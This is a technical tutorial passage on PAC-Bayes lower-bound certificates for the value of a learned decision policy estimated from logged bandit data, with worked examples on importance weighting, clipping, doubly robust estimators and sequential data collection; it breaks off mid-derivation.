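# PAC-Bayes certificates for the value of a learned policy before deployment

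## What a PAC-Bayes certificate says about a policy

A PAC-Bayes certificate is a lower bound on the performance of a decision policy, calculated from recorded data before the policy is deployed. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in a given context, such as a treatment for a patient or an article for a reader. Each action brings a reward, taken here as a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy, written V, is the expected reward it would earn in use, averaged over contexts, the policy's own random choices and the randomness in the rewards. No one can calculate V directly, because the distribution of contexts and rewards is unknown. One could estimate V by deploying the policy, but a trial run of a bad policy can be extremely costly, as Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin point out in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2023).

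The usual substitute is a log of decisions made by an earlier policy, called the logging policy (or behaviour policy). The log records each context, the action taken and the reward. A good log also contains the propensity, which is the probability with which the logging policy chose the recorded action. Unlike ordinary training data, the log shows the reward only for the action taken. To estimate the value of a new policy, analysts commonly multiply each reward by an importance weight w, the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the propensity, and average the results to get an estimate V̂. If the logging policy gives every action a positive probability, V̂ is correct on average for any policy that the analyst picked without consulting the log.

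A certificate is a number L, computable from the log, such that the policy's true value V is at least L with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data. With δ = 0.05, if we collected the log many times and recomputed L each time, L would exceed V in at most about one log in twenty. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's name for guarantees of this type. "Bayes" refers to the prior and posterior distributions over policies, although Bayes' rule is not used.

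For example, a service has logged 10,000 decisions with rewards of 0 or 1, such as no click or a click, under a logging policy that gave every action a probability of at least 0.1. Its current policy has a value of 0.40. An analyst has trained a new policy with an estimated value of 0.50 and will accept a failure probability of 0.05. How much of the apparent gain of 0.10 is real depends on how the analyst arrived at the new policy.

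### Why the estimate for a selected policy is too high

For a policy fixed in advance, the errors in V̂ average out to zero. But analysts usually search the log for a policy with a high V̂, and a candidate can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high by chance. This selection biases the winning estimate upwards, because the expected value of the largest of M estimates is at least the largest true value, which is at least the true value of the selected candidate.

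Suppose the logging policy picks uniformly among ten actions, and the candidates are 1,000 rules that all have a true value of exactly 0.40. For any one rule, a record contributes 10 to the average with probability 0.04, because the logged action matches the rule's choice one time in ten and a match earns a reward four times in ten. Otherwise the record contributes 0. Over 10,000 records, the standard error of V̂ is about 0.02. If the errors were independent across rules, the highest of the 1,000 estimates would be about 0.46 on average. The excess over 0.40 is all noise, and the same rule's estimate on a fresh log would be around 0.40.

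The classical remedy appears in a tutorial by Alquier (2021), *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. For one rule fixed beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V ≥ V̂ − B √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of records and B is the width of an interval that contains every term of the average. In the service's log the reward is at most 1 and the weight at most 1/0.1, so B = 10 and the deduction is 0.12. The inequality does not apply to a rule selected on the same data, because it concerns a rule that someone named first. One can instead require the inequality to hold for all M candidates together. The chance that at least one of M statements fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances, a step known as the union bound, and the effect is to replace ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ). With 1,000 candidates the deduction grows to 0.22, and with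 a million to 0.29. Alquier calls the extra ln M "the price to pay to learn which of M predictors is the best".

The ln M term is modest, but it is finite only for a finite list of policies. Policies with real-valued parameters form an infinite family, so the term is useless for them. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by applying the guarantee to a distribution over policies instead of a single policy.

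### A random policy as a mixture of decision rules

A deterministic decision rule assigns one action to each context. Typically, a parameter θ sets a score for every action in every context, and the rule takes the action with the highest score. A probability distribution Q over θ defines a random policy, called the Gibbs policy of Q. Each time a context arrives, this policy draws θ from Q and takes the action that rule θ picks. Its probability of taking action a in context x is the probability under Q of drawing a rule that chooses a in x.

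Sakhi and colleagues prove that, for any policy, some distribution over deterministic rules reproduces its action probabilities exactly. Suppose there are two contexts and two actions, and a policy takes action 1 with probability 0.7 in the first context and 0.2 in the second. Drawing one action for each context, independently and with these probabilities, gives a deterministic rule. The four possible rules have probabilities 0.14 (action 1 in both contexts), 0.56 (only in the first), 0.06 (only in the second) and 0.24 (in neither). The rules that take action 1 in the first context have total probability 0.14 + 0.56 = 0.70, and those that take it in the second have 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20. With infinitely many contexts, the same construction needs Kolmogorov's extension theorem to guarantee that the distribution exists.

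Because the Gibbs policy is a mixture of rules, its value V(Q) is the average of V(θ) over θ drawn from Q, and its estimate V̂(Q) is the same average of V̂(θ). Both are therefore linear in Q, and a bound on the average value of the rules is also a bound on the policy's value.

### Prior, posterior and the distance between them

The bound involves two distributions over rules. The analyst fixes the reference prior, P, without using the certification data, the records on which the bound will be evaluated. The analyst chooses the posterior, Q, after seeing those records. Bayes' rule need not connect the two, as Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) stress in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, a survey of problems in which a learner sees only the reward of its chosen action. The bound uses no likelihood, and P need not express anybody's beliefs.

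The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = the average over θ drawn from Q of ln( q(θ) / p(θ) ),

where q and p are the densities of Q and P. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If P spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 rules and Q puts everything on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is the ln M of the union bound. If Q settles evenly on the seven best rules instead, it falls to ln(1,000/7), very nearly 5 nats. The new policy in the service's case has a KL of 5. The *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* by Tim van Erven has this correspondence in its subtitle, "A Continuous Union Bound" (*PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) also derives Hoeffding's inequality from the same ingredients), though Alquier notes that the statistician Olivier Catoni regards the bounds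 as more than that.

For Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ², so five nats correspond to a shift of about 3.2σ. KL is infinite if Q puts any weight where P has none. A continuous P gives each individual parameter value probability zero, so there is no certificate for the most obvious choice of Q, which is one concentrated on a single trained network.

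KL also depends on how a policy is written as a mixture, which makes the theorem on mixtures less useful than it first seems. Under the coin-flipping construction, the divergence between two policies is the sum of their divergences in the separate contexts. Two policies that differ by only 0.05 nats in each of 1,000 contexts are therefore 50 nats apart, ten times the figure for the service's new policy. Practical mixtures share parameters across contexts. Sakhi and colleagues, for instance, use linear scores with Gaussian coefficients, so one shift in the coefficients can change the choice of action in many contexts while adding to the KL only once.

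### The basic bound and its proof

Fix a positive number λ, the temperature, and a prior P before looking at the certification data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q at once,

V(Q) ≥ V̂(Q) − ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ − λB² / (8n).

The proof takes four steps. It starts from a quantity that is large when the log flatters rule θ:

h(θ) = λ( V̂(θ) − V(θ) ) − λ²B² / (8n).

For a random quantity X confined to an interval of width B, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expectation of exp( t(X − E X) ) by exp( t²B²/8 ), for every t. For a fixed rule θ, the estimate V̂(θ) is an average of n independent terms of this kind. Applying the lemma to each term with t = λ/n and multiplying the n bounds shows that the expectation of exp( λ(V̂(θ) − V(θ)) ) is at most exp( λ²B²/(8n) ). The second term in h cancels this bound exactly, so for each fixed rule the expectation of exp(h(θ)) over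 possible logs is at most 1.

Next, we average exp(h(θ)) over θ drawn from the prior P and call the result A. Because P does not depend on the certification data, we can swap this average with the expectation over possible logs, so the expectation of A is also at most 1. If P were tuned on the same data, this step of the proof would fail.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with expectation at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, so A ≤ 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

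The last step, the change of measure, carries the result from P over to Q. For every Q,

average of h under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln A.

A is at least the average under Q of exp( h(θ) − ln(q(θ)/p(θ)) ). The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so ln A is at least the average under Q of h(θ) − ln(q(θ)/p(θ)). Since ln A ≤ ln(1/δ), writing out h, dividing by λ and rearranging gives the bound.

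The order of these steps lets the analyst choose Q after studying the data. The only probabilistic step is Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability of an event, A ≤ 1/δ, that does not involve Q. Whenever that event occurs, the change of measure is algebra that holds for every Q simultaneously, including one found by a long search over the same log. The analyst can therefore try a thousand posteriors and report the best certificate without any correction. However, λ and P must be fixed before seeing the data, and trying several values of λ and keeping the best needs a further argument.

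For a fixed λ, the Q with the highest certificate is the Gibbs posterior, which weights each rule in proportion to p(θ) exp( λV̂(θ) ). Flynn and colleagues derive it directly from the change-of-measure step, which becomes an equality for this Q. The Gibbs posterior stays near the prior when λ is small and concentrates on the rules with the best estimates when λ is large. An approximation to it, or a Q from a different training method, also has a valid certificate, but a lower one.

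The proof above assumes independent records. The version in the survey by Flynn and colleagues also allows the logging policy to change in response to earlier rewards. It replaces Hoeffding's lemma with the Hoeffding-Azuma inequality, a counterpart for dependent sequences. In medical statistics, Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, prove a lower bound on the value of randomised treatment rules, with a learning rate η in place of λ. If K is the width of the range of their value estimate, setting λ = ηn/K turns their penalty into the one given here, with B = K.

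The method comes from supervised learning. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997, and David McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999) gave guarantees for an arbitrary prior over an arbitrary class of concepts. Catoni developed the form with an explicit λ, in work that led to a 2007 monograph. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues extended the method to decisions with partial feedback in *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* (2011), when they knew of hardly any earlier use of these bounds outside supervised learning. They applied the bounds to importance-weighted rewards, and later that year a follow-up, *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits*, took the variance of the weighted rewards into account. They wanted to analyse learners that explore as they go.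 Flynn and colleagues report that the bounds have remained loose for that purpose, but that some of the lower bounds for policies learned offline are surprisingly tight.

### The numbers for the service

With λ = 80, fixed in advance, the calculation for the new policy runs as follows.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | V̂(Q) | 0.500 |
| Distance from the prior | 5 / 80 | −0.063 |
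| Confidence level | ln(1/0.05) / 80 | −0.037 |
| Range of the terms | 80 × 10² / (8 × 10,000) | −0.100 |
| Certificate | | 0.300 |

The first deduction accounts for having searched. It would be zero if the analyst deployed the prior itself, and it grows as Q concentrates on rules to which P gave little weight. The second accounts for the 95 per cent confidence level. Moving δ from 0.05 to 0.01 would subtract only another 0.02. The third covers the sampling noise in V̂, and it is pessimistic because Hoeffding's lemma uses only the interval that contains the individual terms. In the uniform-logging calculation above, almost all the terms were 0 and a few were 10, but the deduction is the same as it would be if the terms were split evenly between 0 and 10. A larger λ shrinks the first two deductions and enlarges the third. For these figures 80 is close to the best choice, so a different λ would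 not raise the bound enough to support the policy.

The certificate of 0.30 is below the current policy's value of 0.40, so we cannot tell from this log and this bound, at this confidence level, whether the new policy is an improvement. Its value may well be 0.50, and with a sharper bound or a larger log we might be able to prove that it exceeds 0.40.

### What exactly the bound guarantees

V(Q) is an average over draws from Q. If the service draws a new θ for every decision, it runs the Gibbs policy and the certificate applies. If it draws θ once and keeps that rule permanently, the certificate applies only on average over possible draws. For example, a value of 0.30 for Q could mean that 30 per cent of the draws are perfect and 70 per cent earn nothing. A guarantee for a single draw needs a different theorem, such as the one in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian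 Bounds* (2021), which holds with high probability over the data and the draw together. That theorem replaces KL with the Rényi divergence, a related measure with an order parameter α greater than 1, and covers only the posterior that a given algorithm outputs, rather than all posteriors at once.

A third kind of policy averages the parameters or scores first and then acts deterministically. Engineers tend to like it because it behaves the same way every time, but the basic bound does not cover it. For example, Ishikawa and Tamano prove their theorem for the Gibbs policy. In their main test on real data, from a hospital trial of electronic alerts for acute kidney injury, they instead deploy the deterministic rule given by the posterior mean. Their certificate does not cover that rule, whatever its measured performance. They leave the comparison with Gibbs deployment to an appendix.

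V is also an expectation over contexts and rewards. Even if the true value were exactly 0.30, the average reward over the first hundred decisions would fall below 0.30 about half the time, which would not contradict the certificate. The bound also does not limit how badly the policy performs on a particular group of contexts, because it applies only to the overall average.

The expectation is over the distribution of contexts and rewards that produced the data. The importance weights correct for the switch from the logging policy's choices to the new policy's, but not for a change in who arrives or in what they reward. A certificate from a winter log holds in summer only if contexts and rewards follow the same distribution in both seasons.

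### Which way the inequality points

Some sources state the bound in the opposite direction. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey (Steier, 2025), gives the basic inequality as an upper bound, in which expected return is at most the estimated return plus a penalty containing KL. For the service, with B included, this upper bound would be 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. It is true of the new policy, but it would also be true if the policy never earned a click, so it doesn't guarantee any minimum return.

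The reversal probably comes from supervised learning, where the quantity of interest is a loss and an upper bound is what one wants. Steier describes the loss as negative return a little earlier in the survey, and the inequality would be correct if R stood for that loss, but as printed R stands for return, so the inequality is reversed. The survey credits the result to Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári, but the general theorem in their *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2012) is used to bound an approximation error, which one also wants to be small. Sakhi and colleagues correctly state upper bounds because they work with costs between −1 and 0, where a cost of −1 is a reward of 1. An upper bound of −0.30 on their expected cost is a lower bound of 0.30 on value.

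## Estimating the new policy's value from logged or mixed data

Suppose a news site shows each reader article A or article B, and its log holds four records. Inverse propensity weighting averages the weighted rewards to estimate the value of a policy that nobody has run. In this example the estimate is 0.50, and the certificate starts from it.

| Context | Article shown | Propensity | New policy's probability | Weight w | Reward r | w × r |
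|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Morning | B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening | A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Evening | B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The average reward in the log is 0.75, but the estimate for the new policy is 2.5/4 = 0.625. To see why the weights correct for the change of policy, consider the mornings. The logging policy shows B one time in five and each showing counts three times, so B's click rate enters the average with a factor of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is how often the new policy would show B. In general, write π for the new policy, b for the logging policy and μ(x, a) for the expected reward of action a in context x. Then

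E[ w r | x ] = Σₐ b(a|x) · ( π(a|x) / b(a|x) ) · μ(x, a) = Σₐ π(a|x) μ(x, a),

and averaging over contexts gives V.

An estimator that is correct on average can still give an impossible value in a single case. If the morning reader of article B had clicked, the estimate would have been 5.5/4 = 1.375, although no policy can earn more than 1.

### When the weights can be trusted

The b in the denominator must be the logging policy's actual probability of taking the logged action, so it is safest to record it when the decision is made. Sometimes the study design supplies it. In the kidney-alert trial, for example, Ishikawa and Tamano used a propensity of 1/2 because the trial assigned each patient to an alert or to usual care with equal probability. If the propensities are estimated from data, V̂ is generally no longer exactly unbiased.

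The logging policy must also give some probability to every action that the new policy might take, a condition called overlap. If it never takes one of those actions, the sum above omits that action's reward. When rewards are nonnegative, the estimate is then too low on average, and the lower bound stays valid but loose. Small positive propensities are also a problem because they produce large weights. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) describes how coverage worsens as the number of actions grows, until a log contains few or no examples of many actions in some regions of the context space.

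Finally, actions and rewards must have no hidden common causes, so that, given the recorded context, the choice of action is independent of the rewards the various actions would have brought. This holds by construction if a program chose the action using only the recorded context and a random number. It fails if a doctor gave a drug mainly to patients who looked strong, without recording that impression.

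### Lowering the variance

A simple improvement is to subtract a constant c from the rewards before weighting and add it back afterwards:

V̂ = c + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ( rᵢ − c ).

Under overlap the weights have expectation 1, so this control-variate estimator is unbiased for any c fixed in advance. In the four-record log the weights happen to average 1.375, because B appeared in one of only two mornings. With c = 0.5 the estimate falls from 0.625 to about 0.44. The record of the morning reader who did not click on B added 0 to the plain estimate whatever its weight, but now it subtracts 1.5 from the sum.

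A search that maximises the plain estimate can raise it by favouring whichever actions the log happens to contain, because no record ever lowers the total. Sakhi and colleagues use a control-variate estimator with clipped (capped) weights partly because it reduces this overfitting. They work with costs, and their preferred constant of −1/2 corresponds to c = 1/2 here. Changing c from 0 to 1/2 reduces the maximum of the squared factor (r − c)² from 1 to 1/4. In their tests on four classification data sets converted to logged decisions, the bound with this constant guaranteed an improvement over the logging policy in every setting. It was weakest under near-uniform logging, where a bound for the plain clipped estimator did better on one of the data sets.

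Instead of a constant, one can subtract a prediction. A reward model ν(x, a) predicts the reward of each action in each context. Averaging its predictions under the new policy would give an estimate on its own, but any error in the model would go straight into the result. The doubly robust estimator corrects the predictions with the weighted residuals:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) ν(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ ( rᵢ − ν(xᵢ, aᵢ) ) ].

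With the true propensities it is unbiased however poor the model is. Ishikawa and Tamano work out what the model does to the variance. If an action has propensity p, expected reward μ and reward variance σ² in some context, the variance of its score in that context is

σ² / p + ( (1 − p) / p ) ( μ − ν )².

No model can remove the first part, which comes from randomness in the reward. The second part is zero when ν = μ, and at p = 0.1 it is nine times the model's squared error. The requirement on the model is weaker for comparing two treatments than for valuing one. If the two are assigned evenly at random, a single prediction of the average outcome, ignoring treatment, minimises the variance of the estimated difference.

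The numerical comparison uses a logging policy that chooses uniformly among ten actions and a deterministic rule whose expected reward is 0.7 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, so the rule's value is V = 0.40.

| Estimator | Variance of one term | Standard error, 10,000 records | Width B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 3.84 | 0.0196 | 10 |
| Control variate, c = 0.4 | 2.40 | 0.0155 | 10 |
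| Doubly robust, exact model | 1.59 | 0.0126 | 15.4 |

The last column shows why using a doubly robust estimate can weaken the basic bound, which depends on B and ignores the variance. A model that predicts a constant between 0 and 1 shifts the interval of possible terms without widening it. A model whose predictions run from 0.1 to 0.7 widens it to 15.4, and one with predictions anywhere between 0 and 1 widens it to 2/0.1 − 1 = 19. With the service's KL and the best λ for each width, the total deduction rises from 0.20 to 0.31 for the first of these wider intervals and 0.38 for the second. The lower variance improves the certificate only if the analyst uses a bound that takes variance into account.

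Unlike plain weighting, both estimators also leave the lower bound unprotected when overlap fails. The control-variate estimator in effect assigns a reward of c to an action that the log never covers, and the doubly robust estimator assigns it the model's prediction. If the assigned value is too high, the lower bound can fail.

### Quantities fitted to the certification data

Many analysts prefer a self-normalised estimator, which divides by the total weight instead of n:

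V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

For the four records, the estimate is 2.5/5.5 ≈ 0.45, and it always stays within the range of the rewards. The basic bound does not cover it, because the proof requires an average of independent terms whose expectation is V, and here every term contains the same random denominator. The estimator is also biased. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is r, so its expectation is the value of the logging policy.

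Flynn and colleagues discuss a bound by Kuzborskij and Szepesvári on the difference between the self-normalised estimate and its expectation. A certificate would also need a bound on the difference between that expectation and V. In 2022, Flynn and colleagues knew of no such bound computable from data without further assumptions about the rewards.

If we set c in the control-variate estimator equal to the self-normalised estimate, the weighted residuals sum to zero and the estimator returns c. Self-normalising therefore amounts to choosing c from the certification data. We can use those data to choose c from a short list fixed beforehand, provided we apply a union bound over the list. For two candidates, this adds ln 2, or about 0.7, to the KL and confidence terms.

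A reward model fitted to the certification data causes the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose a very flexible model memorises the reward of every logged decision and predicts 1 for every action the logging policy did not take. Under uniform logging over ten actions, a rule with a true value of 0.40 chooses the logged action in a tenth of the records. In those records the residual is zero, so the score is the recorded reward, which averages 0.40. In the rest, the score is the model's prediction of 1. The doubly robust estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.94.

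One remedy is to fit the reward model on separate records, which leaves fewer for certification. Ishikawa and Tamano avoid the split by including the parameters of both the decision rule and the reward model in θ, with a prior over both. Since the doubly robust estimate is unbiased for each fixed reward model, the proof applies to each fixed θ, and the change of measure then allows any posterior over the pair. The KL term now includes whatever the reward model learned from the data, so a model with many parameters can loosen the bound.

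### Pooling several logging policies

Organisations often have logs from several earlier policies. Suppose policy bⱼ produced a share sⱼ of the records, with the policies and shares fixed in advance and the same distribution of contexts throughout. One option is to divide each record's probability under π by its own propensity. Another is to treat the whole collection as the work of one mixed policy and use the weight

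w = π(a|x) / Σⱼ sⱼ bⱼ(a|x).

These are called balance weights. With them, the terms from any single log are biased, but the biases cancel in the average because summing sⱼ bⱼ(a|x) over the logs gives the denominator, which cancels and leaves μ(x, a) multiplied by π(a|x). The terms are still independent, and Hoeffding's lemma does not require equal means, so the basic bound applies.

Suppose one policy showed article A with probability 0.95 and C with probability 0.05, a later one showed A with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.8, and 5,000 records were logged under each policy. In the mixture, A has probability 0.575 and C has probability 0.425. The table gives the standard error for the rule "always show C", assuming half of its readers click. It also gives the total deduction in the basic bound, using the service's KL and δ and the best λ for each row.

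| Records and weights | Width B | Standard error | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier log only | 20 | 0.0442 | 0.57 |
| Later log only | 5 | 0.0087 | 0.14 |
| Both, each record's own propensity | 20 | 0.0225 | 0.40 |
| Both, balance weights | 2.35 | 0.0086 | 0.05 |

Pooling with each record's own propensity is worse than discarding the earlier log, because the few showings of C in that log each carry a weight of 20. Balance weights remove this problem, but for this rule they barely improve on the later log alone, which already has about 4,000 showings of C. The deduction is much smaller because of the bound B, which has to hold for every rule under the prior, including "always show A", and the later log rarely showed A.

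Balance weights require more bookkeeping because the analyst must be able to evaluate every logging policy on every record, so a file of recorded propensities is not enough.

### Adding fresh rollouts

Sometimes the service can give the new policy a trial run. The records from the trial, called rollouts, have a weight of 1 because the policy being evaluated chose the actions. Suppose the service fixes its new policy, runs it for 1,000 decisions and sees an average reward of 0.50. Hoeffding's inequality for a single policy subtracts √( ln 20 / 2,000 ) = 0.04, so V is at least 0.46, which is above the current policy's 0.40. The 10,000 logged decisions gave a lower bound of only 0.30. The sampling part of the deduction depends on B²/n, so one rollout with B = 1 counts as much as a hundred logged records with B = 10, and a policy fixed before the trial adds no KL term.

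One objection is that a thousand people are subject to the policy before it is certified. Where that risk is acceptable, the log is more useful for finding a promising policy than for certifying it.

Merging the rollouts and the log with balance weights has two drawbacks. If the analyst chose the trial policy by studying the log, the denominator for each logged record depends on the logged rewards, so the terms are no longer independent. However the trial policy is chosen, B must hold for every rule under the prior, and an action that the trial policy never takes can have a probability as low as 0.1 × 10,000/11,000 = 0.091 in the mixture, which raises B from 10 to 11. It is simpler to compute one certificate from each source at δ/2 and report the higher. The analyst can also treat the rollouts as a later round of logging, with each record keeping its own propensity.

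### Data collected in rounds

Many systems repeatedly deploy a policy, collect data and train the next policy on all the data so far. Later policies then depend on earlier rewards, and balance weights can fail badly. Suppose a site logs two records and A's click rate is 0.5. The site first shows A or B with equal probability. If it shows A and gets a click, it shows A with probability 0.9 the second time, and otherwise with probability 0.1. The rule "always show A" has a true value of 0.5, but its balance-weighted estimate has an expectation of 0.32. If the first record shows A, its weight has a denominator of 0.7 with a click and 0.3 without one, so the record gets a smaller weight when it has a reward.

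With each record's own propensity, the expectation is 0.5, the correct value. Given everything before record i, the logging policy in force is fixed and known, so the earlier cancellation gives E[ wᵢ rᵢ | past ] = V(θ) for every fixed rule θ. The errors wᵢrᵢ − V(θ) therefore form a martingale difference sequence, in which each error has mean zero given the past, though its spread may depend on the past. This is enough for the basic proof, which bounds the expectation of the product of exponential factors by bounding the last factor given all the earlier records, then the one before it, and so on back to the first. Flynn and colleagues use this argument for the bound with changing logging policies. The width B must hold in every round, so a system that becomes greedier over time needs to keep its propensities above a fixed minimum. An auditor should also check which theorem a certificate relies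 on, since some theorems in the survey by Flynn and colleagues, including the one behind a well-known learning method by London and Sandler, require a single fixed logging policy.

Repeated checking raises a separate issue. The basic bound holds for one n chosen in advance. If the service recomputes it after each round and deploys as soon as it exceeds 0.40, it has many chances to be wrong. Online PAC-Bayes bounds hold at every round simultaneously. Haddouche and Sakhi (2025), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, prove one by following, for each rule θ, the running product of

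( 1 + t wᵢ rᵢ ) / ( 1 + t V(θ) ),

where t is a fixed positive number that plays the part of λ/n. Each factor has an expectation of exactly 1 given the past, so the product, averaged over the prior, is a non-negative martingale that starts at 1. Ville's inequality, a stronger relative of Markov's, bounds by δ the probability that such a process ever reaches 1/δ. The change of measure then works as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all rounds and all posteriors at once, V(Q) is at least a smoothed estimate minus ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (tN), where N is the number of records so far. The smoothing takes logarithms to damp large weighted rewards, a technique that *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) had developed for a single batch.

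Haddouche and Sakhi turn the bound into a learning method that deploys, in each round, the policy with the best bound on all the data so far. They also propose an adjusted version, which bounds the new policy's gain over the average of the logging policies. Its terms are based on (w − 1)r, which shrinks towards zero as the new policy and the logging policies converge. They prove that the adjusted version approaches the best policy faster as rounds accumulate, provided the best action is distinguishable from the others often enough and always keeps some minimum probability.

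Their experiments treat images as contexts and labels as actions. The correct label earns a reward with probability 0.8 and any other label with probability 0.2. They hold the total number of decisions fixed and vary how often the system redeploys. The table gives the final policy's performance on MNIST, which has 10 classes of handwritten digits, and CIFAR100, which has 100 classes of photographs.

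| Deployments | MNIST, basic | MNIST, adjusted | CIFAR100, basic | CIFAR100, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.766 | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Redeploying helped most where there were many actions, and on MNIST the benefit had run out by ten deployments. Both versions beat an earlier sequential method that learns only from the latest batch. The figures appear to be the share of correct labels rather than the expected noisy reward, because a uniform policy on CIFAR100 scores 0.010 in the appendix, whereas its expected noisy reward would be about 0.21.

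The results depend heavily on the starting policy. The main text describes it as uniform, but the appendix describes a mildly informed one, which fits the numbers better. On CIFAR100, after a hundred deployments from a truly uniform policy, the basic version reached only 0.044 and the adjusted version 0.077. From a strong starting policy at 0.531, they reached 0.630 and 0.649.

These results measure true performance on test images. Haddouche and Sakhi do not report the bound's values alongside them, so the experiments support collecting data in rounds but do not show how tight a certificate from such data would be. The bound also assumes that the distribution of contexts does not change. They prove a variant that lets the distribution change from round to round, but it bounds the average performance over the rounds already played and gives no guarantee for the next one.

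## Bounding the loss and what the bound costs

In the basic bound, the size of the weighted rewards matters only through B, the width of an interval that contains every term of the estimate. Papers that work with losses instead of rewards call it a bound on the loss. Write C for KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ), which is 8.0 for the service. The deduction from V̂ is then C/λ + λB²/(8n), and the λ that minimises it is √(8nC)/B. At that value the two parts are equal and add up to

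B √( C / (2n) ).

B therefore multiplies the whole deduction, including the parts that account for confidence and distance from the prior. A wider interval calls for a smaller λ, so each nat of C adds more to the deduction. For the service, the deduction is 10 × 0.02 = 0.20. Doubling B would have the same effect as discarding three quarters of the records.

In Ishikawa and Tamano's theorem, this constant multiplies the whole deduction. If no propensity is below ε, their doubly robust scores range from 1 − 1/ε to 1/ε. For the service, this range is −9 to 10, so B is again 19, and with the same estimate of 0.50 the certificate would fall from 0.30 to 0.12. The penalty is smaller in a trial that assigns two treatments with equal probability, where B is 3 for doubly robust scores and 2 for plain weighting.

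### Which policies B has to cover

The interval must contain the terms of every rule the prior can draw, including rules to which Q gives almost no weight. The proof averages exp(h(θ)) over the prior before it uses Q, and it relies on the expectation of exp(h(θ)) being at most 1 for each rule. A few rules with larger terms than B allows could push the average above 1.

As a result, B can be much larger than the new policy's own weights. Suppose the new policy takes an action with probability 0.15 where the propensity is 0.1. Its weight on that record is 1.5, but the policy is a mixture of deterministic rules, and each rule gives the record a weight of either 0 or 10. If the prior is built around the logging policy, staying close to the logging policy lowers KL, but B is still 10.

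B has to come from the design of the logging policy or from a change to the weights, because the largest weight in the log can be smaller than the largest possible weight. An action with a propensity of 0.0001 would be missing from more than a third of logs with 10,000 records, yet a rule that chose it would have a weight of 10,000 on any record containing it.

### Clipping the weights

The most common change is clipping, which replaces every propensity below a threshold τ with τ:

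w = π(a|x) / max( b(a|x), τ ).

With clipping, no weight can exceed 1/τ, so B is 1/τ for rewards between 0 and 1. But clipping also discards part of the value of the actions it affects. For example, when τ = 0.2, an action with propensity 0.1 keeps only half of its contribution.

Suppose actions with propensity 0.1 contribute 0.10 of the service's estimated value of 0.50, and actions with propensity 0.5 contribute the other 0.40. The basic bound, with the best λ for each row, gives the following certificates.

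| Threshold τ | B | Clipped estimate | Deduction | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no clipping) | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Clipping helps here because most of the new policy's rewards come from actions that the logging policy took often. It would not help under uniform logging over ten actions, because raising τ from 0.1 to 0.2 would halve both the estimate and the deduction, and the certificate would drop from 0.30 to 0.15. The analyst must fix τ before seeing the certification data, or use a union bound over a short list of thresholds, which loosens the certificate.

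A clipped estimate is biased, but with non-negative rewards the bias can only make the certificate more cautious. For a fixed rule and context, the expectation of the clipped term is

E[ w r | x ] = Σₐ π(a|x) · min( 1, b(a|x)/τ ) · μ(x, a) ≤ Σₐ π(a|x) μ(x, a).

The inequality holds term by term because each μ(x, a) is at least 0 and clipping multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. Averaging both sides over contexts gives V_τ, the expectation of the clipped estimate, on the left and V on the right. Applying the proof of the basic bound to the clipped terms shows that V_τ is at least L with probability 1 − δ. Since V is at least V_τ, L is also a valid certificate for V.

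The argument fails once the analyst subtracts a constant c from the rewards, because r − c can be negative. The expectation of the clipped control-variate estimate exceeds V by the average over contexts of

Σₐ π(a|x) · ( 1 − min( 1, b(a|x)/τ ) ) · ( c − μ(x, a) ),

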